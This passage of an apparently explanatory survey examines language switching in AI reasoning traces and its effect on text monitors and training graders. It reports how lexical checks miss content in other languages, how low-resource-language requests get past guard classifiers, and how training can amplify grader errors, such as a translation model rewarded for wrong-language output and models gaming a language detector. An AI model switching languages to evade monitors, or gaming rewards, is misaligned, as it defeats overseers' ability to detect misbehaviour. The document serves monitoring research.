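# Language switching in AI models and its effect on text-based monitors and reward checks

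## Language switching and the checks that read text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write many languages. Language switching is any change from one language to another, by a user or a model, between messages or within one text. For example, a model may work through a Chinese maths problem partly in English, or a user may open a conversation in English and continue in isiZulu. Switching matters because developers run automatic checks on this text. Some checks look for misbehaviour, and others decide which outputs to reward during training. A check that works well on English can do worse on the same content in another language and let through outputs it should have stopped.

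### Tokens, traces and rewards

A language model processes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. It writes one token at a time, picking each from a single vocabulary that covers all its languages, so an English word can follow a Chinese one. Languages also differ in how many tokens they need to express the same thing. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "undefined", which takes one token, while either of its usual Chinese equivalents takes two.

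Before they answer, reasoning models write a chain of thought, or trace, in which they try steps, check them and backtrack. A trace shows language mixing if it contains words from two or more languages. Li and colleagues found sentences such as "比如当 x = 0 时,因为除法会 undefined" (roughly, "for example when x is 0, because the division is undefined"), which switches from Chinese to English at the last word. To count switches, they mark the first token in the new language and skip formulas, since "x = 0" doesn't belong to a particular language.

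Much of these models' skill comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developer sets a problem with a known answer, the model writes a trace and an answer, and a program compares that answer with the correct one. If they match, the model gets a reward, and the training algorithm makes similar outputs more likely. The trace has no effect on the reward, so if the correct answer is 13535, a trace that switches between two languages before reaching it gets the same reward as one written entirely in English.

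### Monitors and graders

A text monitor is a program or model that reads another model's text and flags signs of misbehaviour. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI describes prompting GPT-4o, a general chat model, to read the traces and actions of a stronger model that was learning to repair software. The stronger model had to make a set of automatic tests pass, and sometimes it cheated. In one trace it planned a function that would skip every test, and the monitor flagged it. Monitoring of this kind is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor may read the model's actions, its chain of thought or both. An alarm can block an action or, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes, call in a human reviewer. Guard classifiers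 are separate models with a narrower job, which is to label a user's prompt or a model's reply safe or unsafe.

A grader assigns reward to a model's outputs during training. OpenAI's developer guide, for a service the company is now retiring, lists several kinds, each returning a grade between 0 and 1. One compares strings, another scores how similar two texts are, another runs Python code, and another is a second model that OpenAI's customers prompt to grade the model in training. The string comparison is the simplest, and one version in Microsoft's documentation returns 1 if the output contains a reference string and 0 if it does not. This is a lexical check, which looks at particular words or strings and ignores their meaning.

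Lexical checks are crude, but they take little compute, and developers use many of them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) extends RLVR from maths to instructions by using a function to verify each requirement. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports 8,887 requirements that code could check, extracted from about 5,000 prompts. About 31% demanded a given word or phrase, 8% forbade one, and another 23% fixed how the text or one of its paragraphs had to begin. Training on checks like these improves what they measure but sometimes worsens what they don't. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares three models from the open OLMo 3 family before and after RLVR on instructions. After training, all three satisfied more of the requirements but gave worse responses.

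A lexical check can miss a statement when it is written in another language. Suppose a teacher searches for solutions in which a student divides by zero, using a word list that contains only "undefined". The list flags "When x = 0, the division is undefined" but misses "当 x = 0 时,除法无意义", which means the same thing. A bilingual colleague would catch both, as would a model that reads both languages well. The mixed sentence from Li and colleagues also matches the list because its one English word is "undefined", so whether mixing defeats a word list depends on which words are in which language. Adding 无意义 to the list would catch the Chinese sentence, but the word can also mean "meaningless", as Li and colleagues point out, so the longer list would also flag students who call their homework meaningless.

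### Why developers read the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to monitor a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through a stack of layers as the model produces each token. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, and the most dangerous things a model might do probably need long series of steps. The second reason is propensity, since models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Outcome-based training also puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good, so intentions that a model has learned to keep out of its answers can still appear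 there.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. However, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues, also at OpenAI, expect models to become harder to monitor this way as they scale, though they base this on proxies they describe as imperfect. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make models monitorable and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

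The necessity argument shows that some of the reasoning must appear as text, and Korbak and colleagues add that pretraining on human writing inclines models to use that text roughly as people do. Neither point is specific to English, since people also write in other languages, such as Chinese. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two things a monitor needs from a trace: coverage, which is whether all the reasoning is there, and legibility, which is whether a reader can follow it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, have a judge model score each from 0 to 4 and take the geometric mean, so a complete but barely readable trace, with a 4 and a 1, gets a 2. A trace can be put into another language without losing any content, in which case coverage is unchanged and legibility falls only for a reader who is weak in that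 language. OpenAI makes the general point that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as on the model being monitored, and language is a clear example, because one monitor may be able to read a trace that another cannot.

### Three places where a change of language meets a check

A user may write a harmful request in a language that the model's safety training barely covered. The request may then get past both the model and the guard classifier that often checks the text as well. Attackers have used low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models, in this way. Because the user chose the language, these cases are not evidence of what the model prefers.

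A model's reasoning may also switch languages partway through, as happened with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. This could make a monitor that reads the reasoning trace less reliable. Developers can counter the switching with a language consistency reward, which gives the model extra reward based on the share of its trace in the intended language. They can also use constrained decoding, which blocks chosen tokens, such as all the Chinese ones, while the model writes.

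An output in another language may also reach a grader during training. Mistakes do more harm here than in monitoring because they compound. A missed trace is a single error, but when a grader scores a certain kind of output too highly, the next update makes that kind more common, and the grader scores it too highly again. If a rule penalises a forbidden English phrase but not its Chinese translation, training favours the translation whenever the phrase is useful. How much language matters depends on the grader, though. A program that compares final numbers will accept 13535 at the end of a Chinese solution as readily as at the end of an English one.

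### Measuring language invariance

A check is language-invariant if it gives the same verdict on the same content in any language. To measure this, a tester needs traces with misbehaviour and traces without it, both in English and in every other language of interest. Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold determines the detection rate, which is the share of misbehaving traces that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless traces that do. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

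A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. In an experiment unrelated to language, Anwar and colleagues trained a small open model to write code that passed the visible tests while evading a monitor, until the monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheats. One form of retraining raised detection to 54.5%, but the monitor also flagged 20.1% of the solutions that did not cheat. Another form raised detection to only 37.4%, with false alarms at 3.9%. The researchers prefer the second, and most people who have to act on alarms would agree.

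To compare languages, then, hold false alarms fixed. Pick a rate, such as 1%. For each language, set the threshold so that 1% of the harmless traces in that language raise an alarm, and record the detection rate D at that threshold. The detection gap is the largest drop from English to any other language:

gap = max over languages L of (D in English − D in L)

Using one threshold for all languages can hide the problem, even though it looks simpler and fairer. In a made-up monitor whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms in English.

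| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless traces | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average score, misbehaving traces | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| False alarms at the shared threshold | 1% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Detection at the shared threshold | 75% | 75% | 37% |
| Detection when each language has 1% false alarms | 75% | 37% | 75% |

The monitor gives harmless text in language A a raised score, perhaps because it scores anything unfamiliar as slightly suspicious. At the shared threshold its detection rate matches English, so a tester who looked only at detection would report no gap, but false alarms are nine times as frequent. This increase is easy to overlook because, if one harmless trace in twenty is in language A and the rest are in English, the overall false-alarm rate is still only 1.4%. Once language A has its own threshold, detection falls by half. Language B leads to the opposite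 error. Every score there is one point too low, so the monitor appears to perform very badly at the shared threshold, yet it separates good traces from bad as well as it does in English and needs only a new threshold.

The measure has some practical problems. A mixed trace has no single language, so testers have to treat mixed text as a separate category with its own threshold. Taking the worst language also exaggerates the gap when samples are small. With 100 misbehaving traces per language and a true detection rate of 80% everywhere, chance alone would make the worst of twelve other languages look six or seven points worse than English on average. A gap of zero does not quite establish invariance either, since a monitor could catch a different 75% of the traces in each language. A pass/fail word list has no threshold to adjust, so testers using one should report both rates side by side.

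### Three claims that need separate evidence

Counting language switches in a model's traces shows whether switching occurs, and comparing a monitor's detection rates on the same content in several languages shows whether switching lowers detection. Neither result would show that models switch because it lowers detection, which would take an experiment. One could train two copies of a model, one of them under a penalty from a monitor, and test whether the penalised copy switches more, particularly into languages the monitor handles poorly.

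The causal claim implies the other two, but both of those could be true without it. For example, a model that never trained against a monitor might switch to English because "undefined" is a token shorter, and a monitor might then misread the result. Detection would have dropped, but that drop would not be why the model switched. The causal claim also does not require the model to plan to deceive anyone. If text that gets past a check receives more reward, training will produce more of it, whether or not the model represents the check.

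Language switching can be viewed in three ways. The first view treats it as a by-product of training that rewards right answers but leaves the language of the reasoning free. The second treats it as a response to training that penalises text a monitor or grader can recognise. The third focuses on users rather than the model's reasoning, and treats switching as a gap in safety training for smaller languages.

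## Switching as a by-product of training for right answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards only the answer, so it makes language switching more common if switching helps a model get answers right. If switching makes no difference, nothing in the reward discourages it. Switching can therefore increase or persist even when no monitor or grader reads the text during training.

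Language mixing appears even in training runs where no reward depends on the wording of the reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, with rewards for correct answers and for placing the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in one reasoning trace, and attributes this to the base model's training on text in many languages, especially those two. Because no penalty applied to R1-Zero's wording, avoiding one can't explain the mixing.

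### How a reward that ignores language can favour mixing

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, 16 in R1-Zero's case, and the algorithm compares them with each other. It converts each answer's reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

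Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them, and makes answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 8 of the 16 answers mix languages and 6 of those are right. The other 8 stay in one language, and 4 of those are right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 10/16, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29.

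| | Right | Wrong | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mixed answers | 6 at +0.77 | 2 at −1.29 | +0.26 |
| 8 answers in one language | 4 at +0.77 | 4 at −1.29 | −0.26 |

The update makes mixed-language answers more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on language. The next group will probably contain slightly more of them, and their share will keep growing as long as they keep scoring higher than the other answers.

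More generally, if a share s of the group mixes languages, then

average advantage of mixed answers = (1 − s) × (success rate when mixed − success rate when not) / standard deviation

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.25/0.484, which is again 0.26. If both kinds of answer succeed equally often, the average is zero and the amount of mixing can drift up or down. If mixed answers are wrong more often, the average is negative and training should reduce mixing.

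The formula holds whether or not mixing causes the success. Longer solutions, for example, may be right more often because they contain more checking, and they also have more room for foreign words. Training would then favour longer solutions, and the share of answers with at least one foreign word would rise even if the model were no more likely to switch at any given point. A rise in mixing during training is therefore good evidence that mixed answers did better, but much weaker evidence that mixing was the reason.

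### Drift towards the stronger language

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) provides the clearest demonstration of this process. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on school arithmetic problems translated into Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell by 82.6 percentage points to 0.3%, and nearly all the rest was in English. Accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%, and it rose fastest between steps 100 and 250, the same period in which English replaced Ukrainian.

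The same model trained on Chinese translations kept 94% of its words in Chinese. Problem difficulty also mattered. Another small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, still wrote 94% Korean after 2,000 training steps on the arithmetic problems, but the Korean share fell to 14.5% when the researchers added harder problems. They argue that harder problems widen the gap between a model's ability in English and in Korean, so English solutions win more of the comparisons.

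Training can reinforce English solutions only if the model sometimes writes them. When the researchers restricted sampling to the more probable tokens, Llama kept 82% of its words in Ukrainian and reached only 64.2% accuracy. This would be expected if the model first writes in English by chance and training then reinforces it. Qwen kept Ukrainian and lost Thai, while Llama did the opposite, so a language's size alone does not explain whether a model stops using it.

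Li and colleagues looked for the same process in Tina-Open-RS1, a small reasoning model, by testing copies saved at successive points in its training on English maths problems. The share of answers that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 73% at step 800 and 100% by step 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed answers also scored higher than those in one language, with 0.68 against 0.44 at step 800. At step 1,200 they scored lower, 0.56 against 0.61, but mixing kept spreading. The samples look small, since every reported share is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 answers per copy. If so, only nine answers at step 1,200 stayed in one language. I would not read much into the reversal or the exact size of the earlier lead.

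### How often models mix, and where

For larger models, Li and colleagues used MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, in English and in Chinese. Besides formulas, their counting program ignores digits, symbols, function names such as "sin", single letters, and groups of two or three capitals, since ABC in a maths solution is usually a triangle. It counts a switch wherever a run of Chinese characters gives way to a run of Latin letters, or the reverse. On the Chinese prompts they found:

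| Model | Main training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | human-style examples and feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B (later release) | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | human-style examples and feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
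| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language consistency reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

In the Qwen family, language mixing is low after pretraining, lower after training on examples and human feedback, and far higher in the first RLVR model. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to people mostly writing, and preferring to read, answers in one language. RLVR removes that preference from the reward.

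Almost all the switching is from Chinese to English. On English prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview switched in only 0.6% of problems, and R1-Zero and R1 never did. Li and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B-Preview switches slightly more often per token in longer solutions, which tend to be for harder problems, so length alone doesn't explain all of its switching.

The researchers sorted the model's switches into four patterns. Most are short phrases that are more precise or take fewer tokens in the other language, such as "undefined", or 相似 ("similar") in an English sentence about similar triangles. Others are technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity" in a Chinese solution. A Chinese solution may also contain stock English phrases such as "wait a minute" or "Final Answer", which the model may have picked up from its training examples. Finally, when the model is stuck, it sometimes abandons Chinese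 and continues in English.

Mixing languages could plausibly help by making the wording more precise or shorter. Switching for stock phrases looks more like habit. Switching when stuck might give the model a fresh start, but Li and colleagues note that the model often still fails to find the answer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested this more directly and found little benefit. The researchers cut off reasoning that had gone wrong and had the model start again, either in English or in Arabic, French or Chinese. Averaged over three maths competitions, a model with 4 billion parameters did about two points worse after changing language, and one with 20 billion did between zero and one point better. The position of the cut mattered more than the language of the restart.

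### Blocking the other language

To test whether language mixing improves accuracy, Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview the Chinese MATH500 problems and prevented it from writing English words, while still allowing formulas. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91% to 85% (paired t-test, p = 0.0017). With the same problems in English and no blocking, the model solved 92.6%.

The result reversed on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank maths questions from China's university entrance exam, where the model did better when it could write only Chinese. It also seems to be stronger in Chinese on these questions, since without any blocking it solved 87.7% of them in Chinese and 84.3% in English. Li and colleagues conclude that QwQ-32B-Preview generally tends to switch to English, which usually improves its accuracy but lowers it on problems the model handles better in Chinese.

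If so, a model that switched only when it helped should do better still. To find such switches, the researchers took points where the model had switched and reran the solution with the switch blocked. They also forced switches at points where the model was undecided between languages. They labelled a switch beneficial if the answer was right only with it, and harmful if right only without it. Of the 2,670 switches they labelled on Gaokao Cloze, 76% made no difference, 14% helped and 10% hurt.

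They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict these labels, and used it to block or force switches while the model wrote. Accuracy rose by 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze and 1.62 on MATH500, averaged over five random splits of the problems. The gains varied a lot between splits, with standard deviations of 2.12 and 1.01 points. Each Gaokao test split held only about 24 problems, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per split. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the largest gain was 3.33 points, or one problem. A probe that picks good switches would strongly support the idea that mixing languages helps, but these tests are too small to establish that it does.

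### Mixing, or just access to English?

These results don't show whether using two languages is better than using one, or whether a model given a Chinese question simply benefits from using English. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closest to separating these explanations in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*. They deliberately trained models to mix languages and compared this with reasoning entirely in either language. They had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, answer Korean questions by reasoning mostly in English but leaving names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They kept traces in which Korean characters made up between 5% and 20% of the text, and trained smaller models to imitate them. They used no reinforcement learning and no penalty on the text.

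| Model and test | English reasoning | Korean reasoning | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, Korean culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, maths | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, exams | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, maths | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, exams | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

Mixed reasoning scored highest in five of the six rows. In maths, however, most of the benefit comes from English. Replacing Korean reasoning with English adds 22.5 points for Gemma and 28.7 for Kanana, whereas putting some Korean back raises one model's score by 7.7 points and lowers the other's by 3.1. Mixing helps more clearly on the questions about Korean language and culture, where it beats the better single language by 4.6 and 7.4 points. Son and colleagues give the sensible explanation that a model reasoning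 about a Korean question purely in English has to translate it first, often mistranslates the culture-specific parts, and gradually loses track of the original wording. The exam scores for English and mixed reasoning differ by less than a point, which is too little to be meaningful when each score comes from a single evaluation.

Mixing languages in training questions can also help. In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026), models trained on questions combining English with another language did better in that language than models trained on comparable single-language questions. However, the result is little evidence about mixing languages in the reasoning, because the study mixed them in the questions.

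Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied 15 languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* and found that forcing models to reason in Latin script, which English uses, or in Han characters, which Chinese uses, notably improved accuracy. This casts some doubt on the claim that mixing itself helps, since a model confined to one script has fewer ways to mix. It fits the broader by-product view, because a model that reasons about an Arabic question in Latin script has changed language, and the change makes a right answer more likely. They also found that the balance of scripts in a trace closely matches the balance in the model's internal representations, so mixing may reflect how the model was already processing the problem.

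### When mixed answers do worse

In *Logic-RL*, by contrast, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded that mixing languages harms reasoning. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on English-language puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Answers containing certain words from other languages generally earned less reward, yet Chinese words became more common as training went on.

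If mixing lowered the reward, training should have reduced it. One possible explanation is that the comparison pooled answers to easy and hard puzzles. Here is a made-up case with 16 answers to each of two puzzles:

| | Mixed answers right | Unmixed answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | 2 of 2 | 12 of 14 |
| Hard puzzle | 4 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
| Both together | 6 of 14 (43%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |

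Mixed-language answers do better on each puzzle but much worse overall, because most of them are attempts at the hard one. Training would favour mixing here, because GRPO reinforces whatever works better on the same question. Xie and colleagues used a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, but on average it also does this. We don't know whether this happened in their runs, and they suggest instead that some Chinese tokens put the network into internal states that happen to be useful. A breakdown of rewards by puzzle would help to decide between the two explanations.

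In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) handle this problem better by using a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of each question and the general ability of each AI model. They analysed 80,532 answers from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages including Amharic and Yoruba. The odds of a right answer were about 1.9 times as high when the reasoning was mostly in English as when it was mostly in the language of the question. An even balance between languages was also associated with right answers, and frequent switching with wrong ones.

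The balance of languages in a trace doesn't determine how often it switches. A 1,000-word trace split evenly between Hindi and English has one switch if all the Hindi comes first and 999 if the languages alternate at every word. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged one switch per 217 tokens on Chinese problems, which is far from word-by-word alternation, so the penalty that Lin and Jurgens found for dense switching doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. The penalty also wasn't entirely consistent. In an earlier collection of traces from 17 models, Lin and Jurgens found no significant link between switching frequency and accuracy.

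These are all associations, and a model may switch a lot because it is struggling. To test for causes, Lin and Jurgens fine-tuned models on examples of mixed-language reasoning, including some from a strong multilingual model, but this hardly changed how the models switched. Training them simply to translate sentences into English had more effect, making their switches more accurate in meaning and raising accuracy on reasoning questions by 2.26 points across four low-resource languages.

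Son and colleagues had more success with mixed examples, but they also used many more of them. Each of their runs had at least 50,000 examples, whereas Lin and Jurgens limited themselves to a million tokens per language, too few for 50,000 reasoning traces.

### Weak points in the case that mixing helps

Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words may itself do damage. Suppose a model has written 因为除法会 ("because the division is") and gives "undefined" a probability of 90%. With English blocked, it has to choose from the other 10% and may produce a phrase it seldom wrote in training. The resulting mistakes would have little to do with the merits of English. The damage can't be severe everywhere, since blocking raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze and Wang and colleagues saw gains from forcing a script. But blocking could still account for some of the 5.6 points. The comparison between Son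 and colleagues' models avoids this problem because each model learned its style of reasoning in training, with no words blocked.

The labels for individual switches have a related weakness. Any edit in the middle of a solution changes the text after it, so some answers will flip between right and wrong even after a trivial edit, such as swapping one Chinese word for a synonym. Without a count of those flips, the figures of 14% beneficial and 10% harmful are hard to interpret.

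The comparison between training stages has a bigger problem. R1-Zero, the purest case of RLVR in the table, switched languages in only 10.9% of problems, barely more than DeepSeek-V3. R1, whose training included a reward for keeping to one language, switched in 27.1%. One would expect the reverse, and the result conflicts with DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero. Li and colleagues suspect that their method of generating text is the cause. They always took the model's most probable next token, so a foreign word with a 30% chance would never appear if a Chinese word had 40%. During its training, R1-Zero sampled at random according to these probabilities, so such a word would have appeared often. The method may therefore hide much of the mixing that occurred during training.

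The later release of QwQ also switched languages in fewer problems than the preview, 29.2% compared with 77.4%, but when it did switch, it did so about 21 times per problem, compared with the preview's nine. Li and colleagues guess that the developer added some pressure to use one language. Other developers have done this. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes giving zero reward to any trace in which a program detects a language other than the prompt's. DeepSeek used a language consistency reward despite a slight loss of performance, because people find the result easier to read. How much a released model mixes languages therefore depends on what its developer tolerates, as well as on whether mixing is useful.

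Such pressure doesn't always work. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that some models rewarded for using the target language still relied on English and Chinese, adding just enough of the target language to pass a crude detector. The pull towards the languages a model handles best must be considerable. But once a reward depends on the language of the text, training for right answers no longer explains everything the model does.

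Li and colleagues call their claim that RLVR promotes mixing preliminary, because the models they compared differ in more than RLVR. The controlled runs on Ukrainian and Korean problems are better evidence for it. There is also good evidence that mixing makes answers more accurate when the model moves into a language it reasons in better, and fairly good evidence that it does so when the model keeps the original terms of a culture-specific question. Little evidence suggests that alternating between two languages helps in itself.

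### Testing the benefit in current models

QwQ-32B-Preview dates from 2024, and its habits may not carry over to the models of late 2026. To test a current model, researchers could sample from it as in training and find points where it switches languages unprompted. From each point, they would have the model finish the solution many times with the switch and many times with the foreign word translated. As a control, they would replace ordinary words at other points with equally improbable synonyms in the same language. If removing a switch lowers accuracy more than substituting a synonym does, the switch was helping. The problems need to be hard enough that the model often fails. At a success rate near one half, reliably detecting a two-point difference takes roughly 10,000 solutions in each condition, compared with the 500 behind the 5.6-point result.

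This would measure the value of single switches. To measure what mixing contributes over a whole training run, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same reward for right answers. Before each update, they would discard the answers that mix languages for one copy, and the same number at random from each group for the other. If the second copy mixed more and ended up more accurate, mixing would have contributed to its accuracy.

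Both tests are worth repeating with questions in English, or whatever language the model reasons in best. If combining two languages itself improves reasoning, access to Chinese should help there too. If the benefit disappears, mixing helped mostly by letting the model reason in English.

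## Switching as a response to pressure on the text

Training for right answers pushes a model towards whichever language it reasons in best. Once a check on the wording affects the reward, training also pushes the model towards text that the check fails to penalise. If the check works much better on English than on Chinese, this second pressure can favour Chinese even when Chinese makes the model worse at its task.

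### How a penalty on words can favour another language

A lexical check compares wording against a list, so it doesn't penalize a statement phrased in a way the list omits. Reinforcement learning makes the outputs that score best more likely, so if unlisted phrasings keep scoring best, the model writes more of them. Translating a sentence changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning, so a second language provides many unlisted phrasings.

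The earlier formula for GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, extends easily to this case. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a flagged trace loses a penalty λ, and a share s of the answers switch language. Then

average advantage of switched answers = (1 − s) × [(success rate switched − success rate unswitched) + λ × (flag rate unswitched − flag rate switched)] / standard deviation

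The by-product view depends only on the difference in success rates. A check adds the difference in flag rates, which is zero if the check flags both kinds of answer equally often.

Take a made-up model that gets 70% of answers right in English and 60% in Chinese. An English-only check flags half the English traces and a tenth of the Chinese ones, which contain a few English terms. A multilingual check flags half of each. With a penalty of 0.5, the average rewards are:

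| Check | English | Chinese | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 | English |
| English-only | 0.45 | 0.55 | Chinese |
| Multilingual | 0.45 | 0.35 | English |

Switching to Chinese lowers accuracy by ten percentage points but also lowers the flag rate by 40 points, so under an English-only check, switching earns more reward once the penalty per flag exceeds 0.10/0.40, or 0.25.

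A penalty can also make a translation more likely without any comparison between good and bad attempts, because a model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1. If training lowers "undefined" from 90% to 50% and leaves the other tokens' scores unchanged, every other token becomes five times as likely, including English synonyms. A Chinese equivalent that had 2% would then have 10%. But the alternative that was already most likely gains the most probability, and in a model that rarely mixes languages, that will usually be another English word.

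The pressure to switch languages also has an effect only if the solution depends on the penalised statement, since otherwise leaving the statement out is easier than translating it. The model also has to write some Chinese in the first place, as with the drift into English.

### What the argument predicts

If switching is a response to pressure from a check on the text, it should be more common when the check is present than when it is absent. The extra switching should appear mostly where the text contains what the check penalises, and it should go towards languages in which the check works poorly. It should disappear if the check becomes reliable in those languages. Adding a check should not affect switching that is only a by-product of training for right answers, unless the check changes which language gives more right answers.

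Evasion would push a model away from the language that checks handle best, but known cases of drift often go the other way. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes reasoning that switched from Ukrainian to English, the language most checks handle best, when no monitor was applied to the text. Pressure from an English word list would have favored staying in Ukrainian. Evasion therefore can't be the general cause of switching, though it could still contribute.

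Some checks would discourage switching. A judge model that rates unfamiliar text as slightly suspicious penalises foreign sentences, so training against it should produce more English. The argument is strongest for checks that treat unrecognised text as harmless, as a word list does.

### A grader that missed the wrong language

The closest evidence comes from machine translation. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve translation into low-resource languages without human translations to learn from. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence, and MetricX, a separate model that estimates translation quality, scored each from −25 to 0 (best). GRPO then reinforced the higher-scoring translations.

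MetricX sometimes gave high scores to translations in the wrong language. For an English sentence about gymnastics that should have been translated into Chinese, it scored a Korean translation at −2.36 and an English paraphrase at −3.08, both near the top of the scale. Repeating the source sentence could earn a perfect score. Training amplified the problem, increasing the share of wrong-language answers from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open multilingual model, from 7.67% to 92.43%.

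Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two parts. A language detector called GlotLID gives any translation in the wrong language the minimum score of −25. Translations that pass get their MetricX score plus 20 times a word-alignment score, which pairs words of similar meaning in the source and the translation:

alignment = 2 × number of pairs / (source length + translation length)

If a ten-word source and its ten-word translation have eight matching word pairs, the alignment is 0.8, which adds 16 points. Padding the translation with ten extra words lowers the alignment to 0.53, which adds 10.7 points.

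The alignment score in the reward favoured translations that mixed two languages, because words copied from the source align very well with themselves. GlotLID often failed to detect the mixture, so the researchers added a second tool, MaskLID, to find the foreign segments and remove them before scoring.

| Version of LLaMAX | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | Overlap with human translations |
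|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.0 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65 | 19.5 |

The human translations averaged 62 tokens. Overlap is the spBLEU score, which counts matching word fragments, averaged over translation into and out of the main test languages. The language check alone stopped the switching but left translations too long, with lower overlap than before training. The full reward raised overlap above its level before training. Human judges preferred the retrained model's translations to the original's in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and 51% of English–Kannada ones, and called another 34% and 39% ties. Both the reward and the evaluation used GlotLID, so the last two wrong-language figures may be slightly too low, but human judges would be unlikely to prefer the translations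 of a model that was exploiting GlotLID's errors.

This is strong evidence that training can turn a grader's occasional mistake about language into a model's normal behaviour, but weaker evidence that models switch languages to avoid a penalty. MetricX didn't penalise anything that the model said in the target language. It detected the right meaning in the wrong language, which would be useful in a misbehaviour monitor and is a defect only because the task was to translate. The researchers had also chosen language pairs that the model handled badly, and repeating an English sentence is much easier than translating it into Swahili. Some of the rise to 92% may therefore come from the model's familiar tendency to favour what it does best, which the grader didn't penalise.

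A grader that ignores language isn't enough by itself to increase switching, either. *Reinforcement Learning for Data-Efficient Code-Switched ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition for people who mix languages as they talk, contrasts with *Mending the Holes*. Its basic reward counted wrong characters. On one test set, 18.1% of transcripts contained characters from an unrelated writing system before training, and 18.6% after. A character in the wrong script is presumably penalized as much as any other wrong character, so the model gained nothing by writing more of them but had no special incentive to stop. Adding a reward for the right script cut the rate to 11.0%.

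### Penalties on words in a chain of thought

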